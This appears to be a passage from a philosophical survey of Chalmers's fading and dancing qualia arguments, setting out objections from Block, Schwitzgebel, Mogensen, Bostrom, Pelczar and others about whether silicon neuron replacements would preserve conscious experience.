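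Block also observes that familiar cases "provide no precedent for such massive unreliability". Chalmers relies on the same fact. If many people had half-silicon brains, the lack of precedent would be strong evidence that Joe is not mistaken. But no one has such a brain, so both sides should expect a lack of precedent.

### Experience that doesn't reach report

Block also objects that even ordinary people's experience doesn't always match their reports. The usual example is an experiment George Sperling published in 1960. People saw a grid of twelve letters for a twentieth of a second and could name only about four. But when a tone sounded just after the letters vanished to indicate which row of four to report, they could name about three of its letters, whichever row it was. They must therefore have taken in most of the grid. Block thinks they also experienced it in detail, and so experienced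 more than they could report. His critics say the extra detail may not have been conscious.

Block (2007), in *Consciousness, accessibility, and the mesh between psychology and neuroscience*, asks how researchers could separate the brain processes behind experience from the machinery that produces reports. This is hard because scientists normally identify experiences by asking people about them. He proposes starting with clear cases, in which people are completely confident about their experience and nobody has a reason to doubt them. Researchers would identify the kind of neural activity that underlies experience in those cases, then look for the same kind in parts of the brain whose contents people never report.

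If that method works, report isn't the only possible evidence about experience. In Joe's case, the method doesn't support the claim that experience continues in the silicon regions, because no neural activity occurs there. A functionalist will object that the clear cases have a pattern of organization in common, and that the chips share it. The method therefore doesn't settle the dispute about Joe, but it gives both sides a better basis for argument than his remarks about the uniforms.

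Sperling's experiment is also weaker support for Joe's kind of error than it first seems. On Block's reading, people had more experience than they could report, whereas Joe reports much more experience than he has. They could also have reported any letter in the grid if the tone had picked out its row, but nothing could bring Joe's faded pink to his attention.

Schwitzgebel has argued that people are poor judges of even their current experience. Asked what they experience at any one moment, some people describe a wide visual field full of detail, with background sounds and the feeling of their feet in their shoes. Others say they experience only the one or two things they are attending to. People's experience is unlikely to differ this much, so one group is probably badly wrong. Checking is hard because wondering whether you can feel your shoes may produce the feeling, much as opening a refrigerator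 to see whether the light is on turns it on.

Rational, healthy people make these large mistakes, which should lower anyone's confidence in step 6. But people could, at least in principle, notice these mistakes or argue about them, and their disagreement is a sign that someone is wrong. Joe's error would leave no sign, so human fallibility makes it less shocking but doesn't provide an example of it.

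### Who has a reason to trust Joe?

Schwitzgebel's main objection would apply even if human introspection were excellent. Schwitzgebel (2022), in an earlier post also called *An Objection to Chalmers's Fading Qualia Argument*, calls it an audience problem. The argument is meant for people who suspect that a silicon brain might have no experience. They already know that such a brain would insist that it was conscious, and they don't believe that claim, or they wouldn't need the argument. Yet step 6 asks them to accept that Joe, whose brain is partly silicon, can't be badly wrong when he says the same thing.

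The patients can be lined up from patient 0, who has no chips, to patient N, whose neurons have all been replaced by chips. The audience trusts patient 0 and distrusts patient N. It would be odd for the audience to trust patient N − 1, who differs from patient N by a single neuron. Chalmers can reply that experience will have faded completely by patient N − 1, so the cases that matter are nearer the middle. But those cases are close to others that the audience has reason to doubt. The setup gives the audience no more reason to extend its trust in patient 0 down the line than to extend its distrust of patient N up the line. Chalmers needs a reason for the audience to trust the patients whose experience is fading.

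The problem arises on either of two views of introspection. On the first, a genuine introspective judgment contains the experience it is about, so it can't be wrong. People who hold this view and doubt silicon experience will say that patient N isn't really introspecting, even if N's reports sound introspective. They then need a reason to think that Joe is. On the second view, introspection is a process that gathers information about a separate mental state, and it can go wrong. If it can go wrong in patient N, it may go wrong in Joe. Making the change gradual doesn't rule out this error, because people often make a mistake more easily when it develops slowly.

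Schwitzgebel illustrates the second view with a deliberately crude model. Suppose a module in the brain handles introspection by querying other regions and basing its judgments on the signals they return. Region B normally hosts the experience of thirst, and surgeons have replaced its neurons with chips. When the module queries region B, the chips return the same signal the neurons would have sent. After careful reflection, Joe concludes that he still feels thirst as vividly as ever. If the thirst has gone, he is wrong even though the module has worked perfectly.

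The point depends only on introspective reports having causes, some of which pass through the replaced regions, so it holds even though introspection is unlikely to be that tidy. Interface equivalence guarantees that those causes stay the same. If silicon doesn't support experience, we should therefore expect Joe's introspective reports to be wrong after the operation, even if the part of his brain that does the judging works properly. The case is different if the surgeons replace the introspection module itself, because a doubter may then deny that any introspection takes place.

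Chalmers gives one reason to treat Joe differently from the fully replaced patient. He says a system with no experience might be completely misguided because "in a sense there is nobody in there to be wrong", whereas Joe is conscious. A commenter on the 2022 post similarly argued that patients partway through replacement have something to introspect, because the audience already grants that they have some experience.

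This shows that we can consistently trust Joe and distrust patient N, because step 6 covers only conscious beings, and on the supposition being tested Joe is conscious and patient N isn't. But it doesn't show that step 6 is true of Joe. All the evidence for step 6 comes from people with living brains, in whom the tissue that sends the introspective signal also, on a biological theory, produces the experience. The operation separates these two roles. Joe still has some experience elsewhere in his brain, but that doesn't make the signal from region B any more informative.

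Schwitzgebel concedes that it would be more elegant if patient 0, Joe and patient N all had experience and all described it correctly. Someone with no settled view might reasonably give that some weight. But people who take biological theories seriously already suspect that nature is less elegant here than functionalists hope, and the argument gives them little reason to change their minds.

### Schneider's chip test

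The philosopher Susan Schneider has proposed an operation like Joe's as a test of whether a material can support consciousness. In her chip test, surgeons gradually replace parts of a person's brain with chips while the person introspects. By this test, the chips support consciousness if it seems as vivid to the person as before, and fail to support it adequately, or at all, if it seems to decline. Schneider wanted a way to learn about possible consciousness in AI systems without first choosing a theory of consciousness.

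Udell and Schwitzgebel (2021), in *Susan Schneider's Proposed Tests for AI Consciousness*, found the same audience problem here. Anyone who worries that chips might imitate neurons without supporting experience will doubt the patient's positive report for the same reason. Schwitzgebel later adapted this criticism to Chalmers. Udell and Schwitzgebel make a similar complaint about Schneider's other proposal, the AI Consciousness Test, which depends on how well a machine can discuss consciousness.

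If the chips match the neurons perfectly, the patient can only report no change, and the calculation for Joe applies. Real chips won't match perfectly, so the patient might report that everything is going grey. That would show that some of the chips were sending signals the neurons wouldn't have sent, but not that the material was to blame, because a badly designed chip made of ideal material could have the same effect. Engineers would presumably adjust the chips until the complaints stopped, which would show only that the chips no longer caused complaints.

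The test is more useful to a different audience. De Weerd found that many defenders of biological views doubt that a chip could do everything a neuron does, but would accept that a perfect functional match was conscious. For them, a patient who went on seeing, remembering and talking normally with half a silicon brain would be evidence that chips can do what neurons do. This still isn't direct evidence about experience, but these theorists already accept the step from function to experience, which Udell and Schwitzgebel's audience rejects.

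Schneider and Schwitzgebel have since written a primer on AI consciousness with David Sahner and Mark Bailey, which Daily Nous' *AI Development and Consciousness* (2025) introduces. It opens with the uncertainty among scientists, policymakers and philosophers about whether and when an AI is conscious. The chip test was meant to reduce this uncertainty.

### Why Schwitzgebel still expects experience in other materials

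In *AI and Consciousness*, Schwitzgebel (2026) concludes that the neural replacement argument fails for two reasons. First, gradual replacement may be the kind of situation in which we should expect introspective reports to fail, because the processes behind them are bound to produce the same words whether or not consciousness continues. Second, as Cao argues, probably only another neuron could do everything a neuron does.

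The two reasons apply to different versions of the operation. The first is that the reports aren't evidence about experience, even if the chips match the neurons. The second is that the chips can't match the neurons, in which case the reports might change and the argument wouldn't reach Joe's case. Someone who rejects Cao's view of neurons therefore still has to answer the first objection, and the second doesn't count against Chalmers's conditional principle.

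Yet Schwitzgebel uses what he calls Copernican reasoning to argue that consciousness doesn't require brains like ours. The observable universe has about a trillion galaxies and at least 10²¹ stars, so it would be surprising if Earth had the only behaviourally sophisticated species. Some of the others may have bodies that run on hydraulics or carry signals as light through tiny channels. If they cooperate, plan and communicate as richly as people do, it would be suspiciously lucky if humans were conscious and none of them were. So consciousness probably doesn't depend on the fine details of human neurons.

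Schwitzgebel doesn't automatically extend this conclusion to silicon, because evolved living materials might all share some crucial feature that computer chips lack. He also has a reason for counting behaviour as evidence in an alien but not in Joe. A viceroy butterfly has wings like those of the toxic monarch, and predators that avoid monarchs avoid it too. Someone who knows that the viceroy looks this way because the resemblance deters predators can't infer from its wings that it is toxic, although it may be. Schwitzgebel applies the same reasoning to machines built to produce humanlike talk, which he calls consciousness mimics.

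The same reasoning applies to a replacement unit, whose designers choose its signals to match those a neuron would have sent. If the aliens talk of pain, their talk didn't originate as a copy of ours, so experience might be the best explanation of it. In Joe's case, the match between chips and neurons is enough to explain everything he says.

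## Whether experience must fade or stop at a definite point

Block and Schwitzgebel dispute step 6 of Chalmers's argument, the premise that conscious, rational people are never badly wrong about their own experience. Other philosophers instead deny that fading and stopping all at once are the only options, or that stopping all at once would be absurd.

The argument resembles the sorites, an ancient puzzle about heaps. A million grains of sand make a heap, and taking one grain from a heap always seems to leave a heap, so repeating the step leads to the false conclusion that a single grain is a heap. Chalmers would have made the same mistake if he had argued that replacing one neuron never ends consciousness, and therefore that replacing all of them can't.

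Chalmers replies that sorites arguments work by ignoring a continuum, whereas his explicitly allows for one. He accepts, at least for the sake of argument, that experience might fade gradually, and even that replacing one neuron might end an experience that was already very faint. He objects to the idea that Joe could be so wrong about his own experience, believing it is vivid when it is faint. Heaps don't raise this problem because they have no beliefs about their size.

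An opponent who accepts step 6 must therefore not only point out that the series contains vague cases, but also describe them so that nobody in them is both conscious and badly mistaken.

### Neither clearly conscious nor clearly not

Mogensen offers such a description. Before the operation, the patient has a vivid experience of the basketball game, E. On the biological theory Mogensen considers, E is a particular pattern of brain activity, N, which binds distant groups of neurons into one coherent representation. Any clearly different experience would be a different brain-wide pattern. Mogensen takes the idea of such patterns from the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene, who thinks a simulation of the right architecture could be conscious. The biological theory adds the requirement that the pattern occur in neural tissue.

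Each chip does what its neuron did, so the overall pattern stays the same as chips replace neurons, and Joe never passes from N to a fainter pattern. Only the material changes, and that affects whether the pattern still counts as *brain* activity. It clearly does when one neuron has been replaced and clearly doesn't when all of them have, but somewhere in between there is no fact about whether the mix of cells and chips is a brain. If E is N, then there is no fact about whether Joe has E either. But he definitely has no other experience, because no other pattern of the right kind is present.

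Mogensen compares this to replacing the bronze in a statue of Aristotle with gold, one tiny piece at a time, without changing the statue's shape. At some point it becomes indeterminate whether the pedestal holds a bronze statue of Aristotle, but it never holds a bronze statue of anyone else. Similarly, Mogensen's Joe has either the original vivid experience or none, and it is indeterminate which, whereas Chalmers's Joe definitely sees a washed-out pink.

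Mogensen makes this precise with supervaluationism, a theory of vagueness that considers all the acceptable ways of making a vague word exact. Suppose we make "brain" exact by setting a minimum share of living neurons, and that any minimum from 30 to 70 per cent is acceptable. A claim is true if it holds under every acceptable minimum, false if it holds under none, and otherwise neither. A patient with 90 per cent of their neurons has E, and a patient with 20 per cent doesn't. If a patient has 50 per cent, the organ counts as a brain under half of the acceptable minimums, so "this patient has E" is neither true nor false, though we can call it half true. The range from 30 to 70 per cent covers about 34 billion neurons, and replacing one of them lowers the degree of truth by about 3 × 10⁻¹¹.

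We can't truly say of any particular neuron that E was present before the surgeon replaced it and absent afterwards, so in that sense experience doesn't stop suddenly. No one violates step 6 either, because under any one minimum, a patient either has E in full and describes it correctly or has no experience to be wrong about.

Joe may still insist that he is definitely conscious. Mogensen thinks this raises no new difficulty, since anyone who rejects organizational invariance already accepts that the fully replaced patient will say the same. Chalmers also presents step 6 as a generalization from familiar cases, none of which is an agreed example of a borderline conscious being.

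Under every acceptable minimum, there is some neuron whose replacement ends E. The general statement that such a neuron exists is therefore true, although it is not true of any particular neuron that replacing it ends E. Mogensen acknowledges this oddity and has a second reply for readers who find it hard to accept.

### Whether consciousness can be indeterminate

Many philosophers, including Chalmers and Searle, think that there can't be borderline cases of consciousness. We can easily picture a man who is neither clearly bald nor clearly not, but when we try to picture a borderline experience, we tend to imagine a very dim one, such as a barely noticeable twinge, which is still definitely an experience. It is hard to see what could lie between feeling the twinge and feeling nothing.

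Mogensen replies that the view that consciousness has a sharp boundary rests mostly on intuition, with few explicit arguments, and that evolution counts against it. Our ancestors changed gradually over billions of years, from single cells to human beings. If consciousness has a sharp boundary, then some creature was conscious although its almost identical parents were not, unless everything is conscious or nothing is.

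Godfrey-Smith's *Gradualism and the Evolution of Experience* (2021) describes a view, popular in the late twentieth century, that experience is what perception, memory and similar functions are like "from the inside". The view fits this gradual history well, since it implies that experience came into being gradually as sensing, acting and learning evolved. But it explains borderline experience by borderline functions, and all of Joe's functions are intact. Evolution gives us a reason to accept that some creatures are borderline cases, but not that Joe is one. Mogensen relies on the biological theory to argue that he is.

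Mogensen also thinks that critics who insist on a sharp boundary come close to begging the question. What counts as brain activity is obviously vague, so if consciousness is a form of brain activity, we should expect it to be vague too. This seems right about the burden of proof. Still, someone who was already convinced that consciousness is sharp, for reasons unconnected with neuron replacement, could treat that as evidence against the theory that consciousness is a form of brain activity. They would also have to treat it as evidence against most other physical theories of consciousness, which, as he points out, also have vague boundaries.

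### A vivid experience that simply ends

Some philosophers, called epistemicists, think that vague words have exact boundaries that we can't discover. If they are right, there is one neuron whose replacement turns a brain into something else. On the biological theory, the patient's experience would stop when that neuron was replaced, while colours still looked bright. Mogensen's second reply is that such a sudden end wouldn't be absurd.

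He imagines writing "Teru is wearing brightly colored yellow socks" over and over down a page, pressing more lightly each time, until the pencil leaves no sentence at all. However faint the writing gets, any sentence that can still be read describes socks of the same bright yellow. The marks on the paper are the vehicle, and what they mean is the content. The vehicle degrades gradually, while the content stays the same until the vehicle is gone.

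Experiences also have content, such as a bright yellow patch on a player's jersey, but the experience of the patch is presumably not itself yellow. During the operation, the experience might degrade as the handwriting does, while the jersey still looks bright yellow. At some point the jersey would stop looking like anything, and that point need be no more mysterious than the point where the handwriting becomes illegible.

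Mogensen relies on a modest version of an idea that goes back to the philosopher G. E. Moore to show that Joe makes no strange mistake. When you try to attend to your experience of a blue sky, you mostly attend to the blue of the sky. If people rarely observe their experiences except through their content, Joe would be bafflingly wrong only if he got the content wrong, and he gets it right because it hasn't changed. He may miss the degradation of the vehicle, which introspection was never good at detecting.

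This second reply doesn't clearly require consciousness itself to be vague, so it may suit people who reject borderline experience. But they would have to make sense of an experience that has badly degraded even though everything in it seems the same as before. Some will say that the experience is ordinary and only its physical basis has degraded.

The reply also works better for opponents of Chalmers who think experience is brain activity than for those who think it is something further that a law of nature ties to brain activity. On the first view, experience ends when the brain activity ends, and nothing else needs explaining. On the second, the law must include the cut-off, so Chalmers's objection to brute discontinuities still applies.

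### Replacing only the visual neurons

Both replies assume that the patient never has a different experience along the way. That is easiest to believe if the surgeons choose neurons at random. Suppose they instead replace all the neurons that encode visual information before any others. The patient would then presumably still hear the crowd and feel the headache but see nothing. This patient would be definitely conscious and would still praise the uniforms, which is the kind of error that step 6 excludes.

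Mogensen has to deny that the patient would be in this state, and he does so by appealing to phenomenal holism, the view that each part of your experience is conscious only because it belongs to your total experience at that moment. A headache may outlast a change in what you see, much as a sound wave can pass from air into water, but at every moment it depends on the total experience it is then part of. If the total experience is a brain-wide pattern, and the headache is part of that pattern, then the neurons that encode the headache produce a conscious headache only as part of a larger pattern of brain activity.

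After chips replace the visual neurons, the larger pattern is the same as before but runs partly on chips. If it still counts as brain activity, the patient has the whole of E, including the sight of the uniforms. If it doesn't, the patient has no experience at all, not even the headache. If it is indeterminate whether the pattern counts, it is equally indeterminate whether the patient has any part of E. The patient does not hear without seeing in any of these cases.

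Mogensen explains why this doesn't imply that people who are blind because of damage to the visual cortex have no experience either. Their remaining neurons form a brain-wide pattern that lacks visual information and consists entirely of neural activity. In the patient with visual chips, the same neurons belong to a pattern that includes visual information carried by the chips, so there is some doubt about whether that pattern is brain activity.

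Holism has a surprising consequence for people who favor biological theories because they doubt that silicon can support experience. If the visual neurons are a small enough share of the brain, the mixed organ is still clearly a brain, and the patient sees the uniforms vividly through chips. If the surgeons then replace the neurons for hearing and smell, it may become indeterminate whether the patient sees anything, even though the visual system has not changed since the first operation. A bronze statue with a gold hand may well still be a bronze, but it is harder to believe that whether someone sees red depends on what their smell neurons are made of.

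Mogensen regards holism as plausible but controversial, and notes that critics can reject holism, unlike vagueness, without begging the question. In its favour, holism explains why everything a person experiences at one time seems to belong to a single overall experience, and it fits theories on which consciousness requires the brain to share information widely. But the neuroscientist Victor Lamme holds that activity in a limited region at the back of the brain can be enough for a visual experience. If so, experience may be built from parts that are conscious in their own right, and the patient with visual chips could lose only sight.

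Chalmers can't easily use Lamme's theory to rescue his argument. The theory suggests that even healthy people can have experiences they can't report, because local activity at the back of the brain may never reach the processes behind introspection. That undermines step 6. Chalmers also accepts holism, with some caveats, so he can't use the patient with visual chips against Mogensen. Block, who favours a theory like Lamme's, can't use Mogensen's reply, but he rejects step 6 anyway.

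A critic who wants to keep step 6 and reject holism needs a different argument against holism. Mogensen mentions one by the philosopher Geoffrey Lee, who also argues that theories based on widespread sharing of information don't require holism. Mogensen thinks his version of holism is weak enough to escape Lee's objections, though he doesn't defend this in detail.

### A sudden drop from a smooth equation

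Sebastián and Martínez defend a sudden stop in a different way. In *Gradualism, bifurcation and fading qualia* (2024), they warn against assuming that abrupt changes must have abrupt causes. What matters about a system is often the level at which it settles, and a tiny change underneath can abolish that level altogether. Mogensen discusses their example, in which H measures how vivid a person's experience is, L corresponds to the number of active neurons, and

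dH/dt = LH + H³ − H⁵.

(L can be negative, so it must be a rescaled count.) The system is at rest when the right-hand side is zero. That happens at H = 0, and also wherever

H² = ½(1 ± √(1 + 4L)).

If L is −0.2, this gives two positive levels, 0.85 and 0.53. The upper level is stable, meaning H returns to it after a small disturbance. The lower one is a tipping point. H climbs to 0.85 if it starts just above that point and falls to zero if it starts just below.

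As L decreases, the two levels move towards each other. They meet when L is −¼ and H is √½, or about 0.71. If L falls any further, the number under the inner square root is negative and both levels vanish. Zero is then the only stable level, so H drops from about 0.71 to 0. Putting back the last neuron wouldn't restore the experience, because zero remains stable until L has risen to 0. *Subcritical Pitchfork Bifurcation*, a set of lecture notes on systems of this type, describes the same one-way behaviour. A surgeon therefore couldn't turn experience on and off by swapping one neuron back and forth, one of the possibilities Chalmers found bizarre.

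Chalmers holds that a steep but continuous change is still fading, and he meant this to cover nonlinear dynamics too. Sebastián and Martínez have a partial answer. If we wait for each patient in the series to settle, none settles at a vividness between 0 and 0.71.

Mogensen nevertheless objects that Sebastián and Martínez give no positive reason to think that vividness obeys an equation like this one. He adds that H doesn't jump, since it passes through every value on its way down, and that without further assumptions we can't say how quickly it falls.

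The equation supports this last objection, because H falls more slowly when the final push is smaller. If L ends up a small distance δ below −¼, H stays near 0.71 for at least about π ÷ (2√δ) units of time. Suppose that replacing all 86 billion neurons would lower L by 1 in total. The neuron that takes L past the threshold can take it at most 1.2 × 10⁻¹¹ too far, so H stays near 0.71 for at least 460,000 units. If a unit is a millisecond, that is nearly eight minutes before H drops sharply, though noise could shorten the wait. The patient's experience then passes through every degree of faintness while the patient is still praising the uniforms.

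In this equation, experience also fades gradually before the drop. The upper level is 1 when L is 0, and by the time L reaches −¼ the experience has lost 29 per cent of its vividness without the patient noticing. A different equation might make that loss smaller.

Sebastián and Martínez could say that only stability changes abruptly, and that consciousness depends on stability rather than on the value of H. Mogensen answers that this can't be true if H is vividness, because any vividness above zero, stable or not, means there is some experience. H would have to be some other quantity, and its stability would have to depend on the amount of neural tissue even when the functional organization stayed the same. It isn't clear what that quantity could be.

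Neuroscientists use sudden transitions of this kind to explain what happens in the brain when information becomes conscious. *A dynamic bifurcation mechanism explains cortex-wide neural correlates of conscious access* (Klatzmann, Froudist-Walsh and colleagues, 2025) proposes one example. But a transition in neural activity depends on how the neurons affect one another, so perfectly matched chips would reproduce it. Sebastián and Martínez need a transition that is caused by the loss of neurons and occurs even though the activity stays the same.

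### Less experience of the same kind

In *Quantity of experience* (2006), the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggests another way for experience to diminish without Joe being wrong about it. He first argues that two brains in exactly the same state have two experiences, not one shared experience. If they shared one, copying a brain in severe pain would add no pain to the world, so there would be nothing wrong with doing it.

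Bostrom then argues that the amount of experience needn't be a whole number. He assumes that a computer running the right program would be conscious, and imagines building one from parts that each work correctly only 99 per cent of the time. Over a thousand operations, such a machine would get everything right about once in 23,000 runs. On those lucky runs, it goes through the same steps as a reliable computer. Now consider only the lucky runs of a series of machines whose parts range from perfectly reliable to completely random. At the reliable end the program is running and there is experience, but at the random end the machine has merely imitated the program by chance.

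A sharp cut-off between the two ends would be arbitrary, and the machines in the middle don't produce only some parts of the experience. Bostrom concludes that they produce less of the same experience, so a machine might have, say, 0.85 of a mind. If the experience is a pain, it feels the same at 0.3 units as at 1. There is less of it in the way that there is less pain when one person has a headache than when two people have identical ones. Bostrom also considers saying that it is indeterminate whether the middle machines run the program, but thinks fractions could express truths that our ordinary idea of a mind is too imprecise to express.

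If Joe's experience diminished in this way, he would still see the same red and feel the same throbbing headache, so he would have no change to notice. Bostrom thinks this undercuts Chalmers's argument, though he doesn't claim that organizational invariance is false.

Joe's case differs from that of the unreliable computer, however. The middle machines have less experience because their parts are less disposed to work correctly, which is a difference in functional organization. Joe's chips are as reliable as the neurons they replaced. Bostrom shows how the quantity of experience could vary, but he gives no reason why silicon should reduce it, and his own assumption that the right program is enough for consciousness implies that it shouldn't.

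Mogensen adds that the proposal doesn't explain what happens at the end of the series. If every reduction, including the last, leaves the character of the experience unchanged, then the fully replaced patient still has an experience of that character and is therefore conscious. If the last reduction is the exception, a vivid experience suddenly disappears, and Bostrom never disputes Chalmers's view that this is implausible. Bostrom could reply that the last step removes only a tiny quantity of experience, no more than any step before it. His proposal would then be much like the fading handwriting, and he would also have to explain how an experience can end without first becoming less vivid.

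## Switching between neuron and substitute, and replacing in reverse

The fading qualia argument doesn't rule out an operation that gradually turns red experiences into equally vivid blue ones. To show that functional isomorphs also have the same kind of experience, Chalmers uses the dancing qualia argument, which relies on a switch instead of a gradual operation.

### Two circuits and a switch

Suppose a person looking at an apple experiences red while their silicon isomorph experiences blue. A series of brains connects the two, with 10 per cent of the neurons replaced in the first, 20 per cent in the second, and so on. The experience changes from red to blue in ten jumps, so the largest jump must cover at least a tenth of the distance. If red and blue were, say, a hundred barely noticeable differences apart, at least one jump would cover at least ten of them. Two neighbouring brains in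 the series would therefore differ in only a tenth of their parts, yet have experiences that anyone who had both could tell apart.

Chalmers imagines that he has the first of these brains and that someone called Bill has the second. For simplicity, he supposes that their experiences differ as much as red differs from blue. Surgeons copy the silicon circuit that sets Bill apart and install it in Chalmers's head, next to the neural circuit that does the same job. Both circuits always receive signals from the rest of the brain, which keeps their states matched, but a switch determines which one sends signals back.

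The spare circuit makes no difference to what Chalmers sees while it is idle. Flipping the switch makes him physically the same as Bill, apart from some idle neurons. Bill experiences blue, so Chalmers now does too. If someone flips the switch back and forth, his experience alternates between red and blue.

He can't notice this, because the rest of his brain receives exactly the signals it would have received if nobody had touched the switch. He doesn't start, exclaim or lose his train of thought. He also doesn't silently judge that something odd has happened, unless judgments can change without any change in how the brain functions. Chalmers finds it absurd that a rational person could look straight at an apple while its apparent colour changed completely, and be unable to notice. He concludes that this is almost certainly impossible under the laws of nature.

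He adds that the argument also works against absent qualia. If experience faded during replacement, it would be much more vivid at one stage than at another with a tenth more of the brain replaced, and switching between the two would make experience alternate between vivid and tepid.

The switching version of the argument requires some experience at both positions of the switch. If one position produced none, it would be unsurprising that the person didn't notice the gap, since they would have no experience during it. Mogensen makes this point about swapping a single neuron, and cites evidence that ordinary experience may consist of separate frames with gaps between them. Mogensen's own view is that experience becomes indeterminate instead of faint. On this view, no stage definitely has a different experience from the original, so there is no second experience for the switch to produce.

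### Why the circuit must be small

If the switch replaced half the brain, an opponent could say that flipping it creates a new person, who notices no change because they never saw red. Chalmers thinks a switch might replace 20 or 25 per cent of the brain without raising this problem.

Smaller circuits are safer in this respect, but they make slight differences in experience harder to rule out. Dark red and a slightly darker red may have nine shades between them, each indistinguishable from the next. If silicon shifted experience only that far, each of the ten steps could be too small to notice, and we should then expect the person not to notice a flip. With four steps instead of ten, only a shift made up of four unnoticeable changes could escape detection, but each flip would replace a quarter of the brain.

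This conflict disappears if colour experience depends mostly on one small area of the visual cortex. A single switch could then replace that whole area and little else, so any noticeable shift would happen in one flip. This wouldn't work if experience depends on a pattern across the whole brain, as it does according to Mogensen's holism.

Chalmers admits three other loopholes. Colours at the edge of the visual field might change unnoticed if the person isn't attending to them, though they would presumably have to change back as soon as the person did. Speed might also matter, because surgeons can't exchange circuits between a living brain and a much faster silicon one. They could slow the silicon brain down first, so this loophole requires that a change of speed alters colour experience when a change of material doesn't. Finally, two physically identical people might experience different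 colours because one was born in the northern hemisphere and the other in the southern, and switching circuits wouldn't change where either was born.

Chalmers regards all three possibilities as coherent but arbitrary. The one about history matters most, because it limits what we can learn from the switch about two different people. In *On an argument for functional invariance* (2008), Pelczar objected that arguments of this kind establish at most that one person's experience can't change while their functional organization stays the same. They leave open whether two people with the same organization have the same experience. For example, a silicon circuit might produce an experience of red in someone who grew up with neurons and blue in someone who never had any.

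Pelczar has since defended a version of the argument that deals with this. In it, a switch swaps circuits between two people's brains. The first brain is entirely neural, and the second is neural except for an artificial visual cortex. After the swap, the second brain is entirely neural and physically identical to the first as it was before. If physically identical brains have identical experiences, the second person now sees the apple as the first person did. If the swap didn't change the second person's experience, the two must have seen the apple alike before the swap too. Most people with biological theories would accept the assumption about identical brains, since they think that what a brain is made of matters, not where it came from.

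Pelczar identifies two controversial premises in both versions. The first is that flipping the switch can't change what the person believes. Chalmers supports it mainly by saying there is "no room" for new beliefs, and Pelczar expects someone like Block to answer that the new circuit's inorganic material makes room for them. The second is that the person can't be wrong in believing that nothing has changed.

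### A change of experience and an experience of change

Van Heuveln, Dietrich and Oshima (1998) argue in *Let's Dance! The Equivocation in Chalmers' Dancing Qualia Argument* that Chalmers confuses a change of experience with an experience of change. They call the patient CarboBob when his own visual cortex is connected and SiliBob when the silicon copy is. CarboBob experiences red and SiliBob experiences blue, so flipping the switch changes the experience, but it doesn't follow that either of them experiences the change. They think phrases like "before the system's inner eye" encourage the mistake by suggesting that a spectator elsewhere in the brain watches whatever colours the cortex supplies.

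Van Heuveln and colleagues also argue that there would be no experience of change. To notice that an apple has changed colour, you have to compare how it looks now with how you remember it. SiliBob remembers looking at an apple a moment ago, because his memory has the same functional organization as CarboBob's. But they think people remember a colour by reconstructing it, using some of the mechanisms that produced the original experience. Those mechanisms are in the visual cortex, which is now silicon, so SiliBob remembers the apple as blue and notices no change.

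If this is right, the failure to notice is no longer absurd. Chalmers agrees that the patient would judge that nothing had changed, but thinks a rational and attentive person should be able to notice the change. But nobody can detect a change in experience by comparing the present experience with a memory that has changed to match. Similarly, if everything doubled in length, including the ruler, nobody could discover it by measuring.

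In another thought experiment by van Heuveln and colleagues, the switch instantly replaces Bob's whole brain with a silicon copy and destroys the original. SiliBob is then exactly as he would have been if CarboBob had never existed, so he has no access to CarboBob's red. They think the same must be true when only the cortex changes, unless we imagine a spectator in the rest of the brain. This argument is less persuasive than the point about memory, because Chalmers keeps the circuit small so that the same person is there before and after the flip. The remaining nine-tenths of the brain might be enough for that person to survive, even if it isn't enough for them to see an apple.

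The point about memory doesn't cover every case, because some comparisons don't involve the past. Hawthorne (2006), in *Direct Reference and Dancing Qualia*, describes a man called Fred who learns that the right-hand side of his field of experience is going to dance. Suppose Fred is looking at a plain red wall, and the switch controls only the circuit for the right half of what he sees. When someone flips it, the left half of the wall looks red to him and the right half looks blue, but he still says the wall is the same colour all over. Both colours are in his present experience, so he doesn't need to remember how the wall looked before to compare them, and he still gets the comparison wrong.

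This repair answers the objection about memory, but it leaves the argument dependent on the same premise about introspection as the fading qualia argument. Some will think Joe could be badly wrong about his experience because the chips send the signals his neurons would have sent. They will say the same about Fred, since whatever part of his brain compares the two halves of the wall receives the signals it would have received from two red halves. The switch gives them no new reason to think such a mistake is impossible, even though Fred's mistake would be more dramatic.

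Chalmers says the experiment could in principle be performed but would be pointless, since we know he would report a constant shade of red. He thinks this report would be evidence that is hard to dispute seriously. But he expects the same report whether or not his colour experience changes, so it can't favour either hypothesis, just as Joe's enthusiasm for the uniforms can't.

In 1995 Chalmers thought the dancing argument was much stronger than the fading argument, but Mogensen reports that by 2010 he preferred the fading argument. Mogensen doesn't give Chalmers's reason, but the objection about memory would be a good one. In the fading case, Joe is wrong about what he is experiencing now, however long he attends to it, whereas the standard dancing case also requires the patient to keep track of a change. People are known to miss large changes. In some experiments, they don't realize that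 the person they are talking to has been replaced by someone else during a brief interruption. They could have caught the change if they had been looking for it, which Chalmers's patient could not, but the experiments still make it less shocking that someone could miss a change.

### When the two circuits drift apart

Aides argues in *Yet Another Objection to Fading and Dancing Qualia* that a patient might notice the switching. If the brain is indeterministic, two matched circuits that receive the same signals can drift into different states. Aides compares them to two runs of a computer program that uses random numbers to make an abstract video. Each video looks fine by itself, but a film that alternates between their frames may flicker.

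A simpler example shows how this can happen even if the match is perfect. Suppose a circuit outputs 0 or 1 at random when it starts and repeats that digit forever. A second circuit of the same design has the same probabilities. Half the time, the two start with different digits, and switching between them at every step then gives 0101…, which neither could produce alone. The rest of the brain might well respond to this alternation.

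Matching probabilities are therefore enough for a permanent replacement but not for switching between two circuits that run side by side. The surgeons can solve this by copying the active circuit's state into the idle one at each flip. In the example, the second circuit would then continue with the first circuit's digit. Van Heuveln and colleagues assume such an update in their version.

Even without the update, the objection is little help to someone who doubts that silicon supports the same experience. The patient would notice irregular signals rather than a change from red to blue, and would notice them just as much when switching between two noisy circuits of living neurons.

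### Molecules that come and go

Chalmers has a further argument against anyone who accepts dancing qualia. The molecules in a neuron are constantly moving and changing. Evolution has kept the neuron's function fairly steady because function affects survival, but there has been no selection pressure to stabilize details that don't affect function. If those details help determine what we experience, our own qualia may be dancing right now. We dismiss this possibility because we think we would notice, but someone who accepts dancing qualia can't give that reason.

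Pelczar asks whether you are less certain that your qualia aren't dancing right now than that E = mc². Most people are probably at least as certain. But someone whose qualia were dancing would feel just as certain that they weren't, so the feeling is a weak reply to the sceptic.

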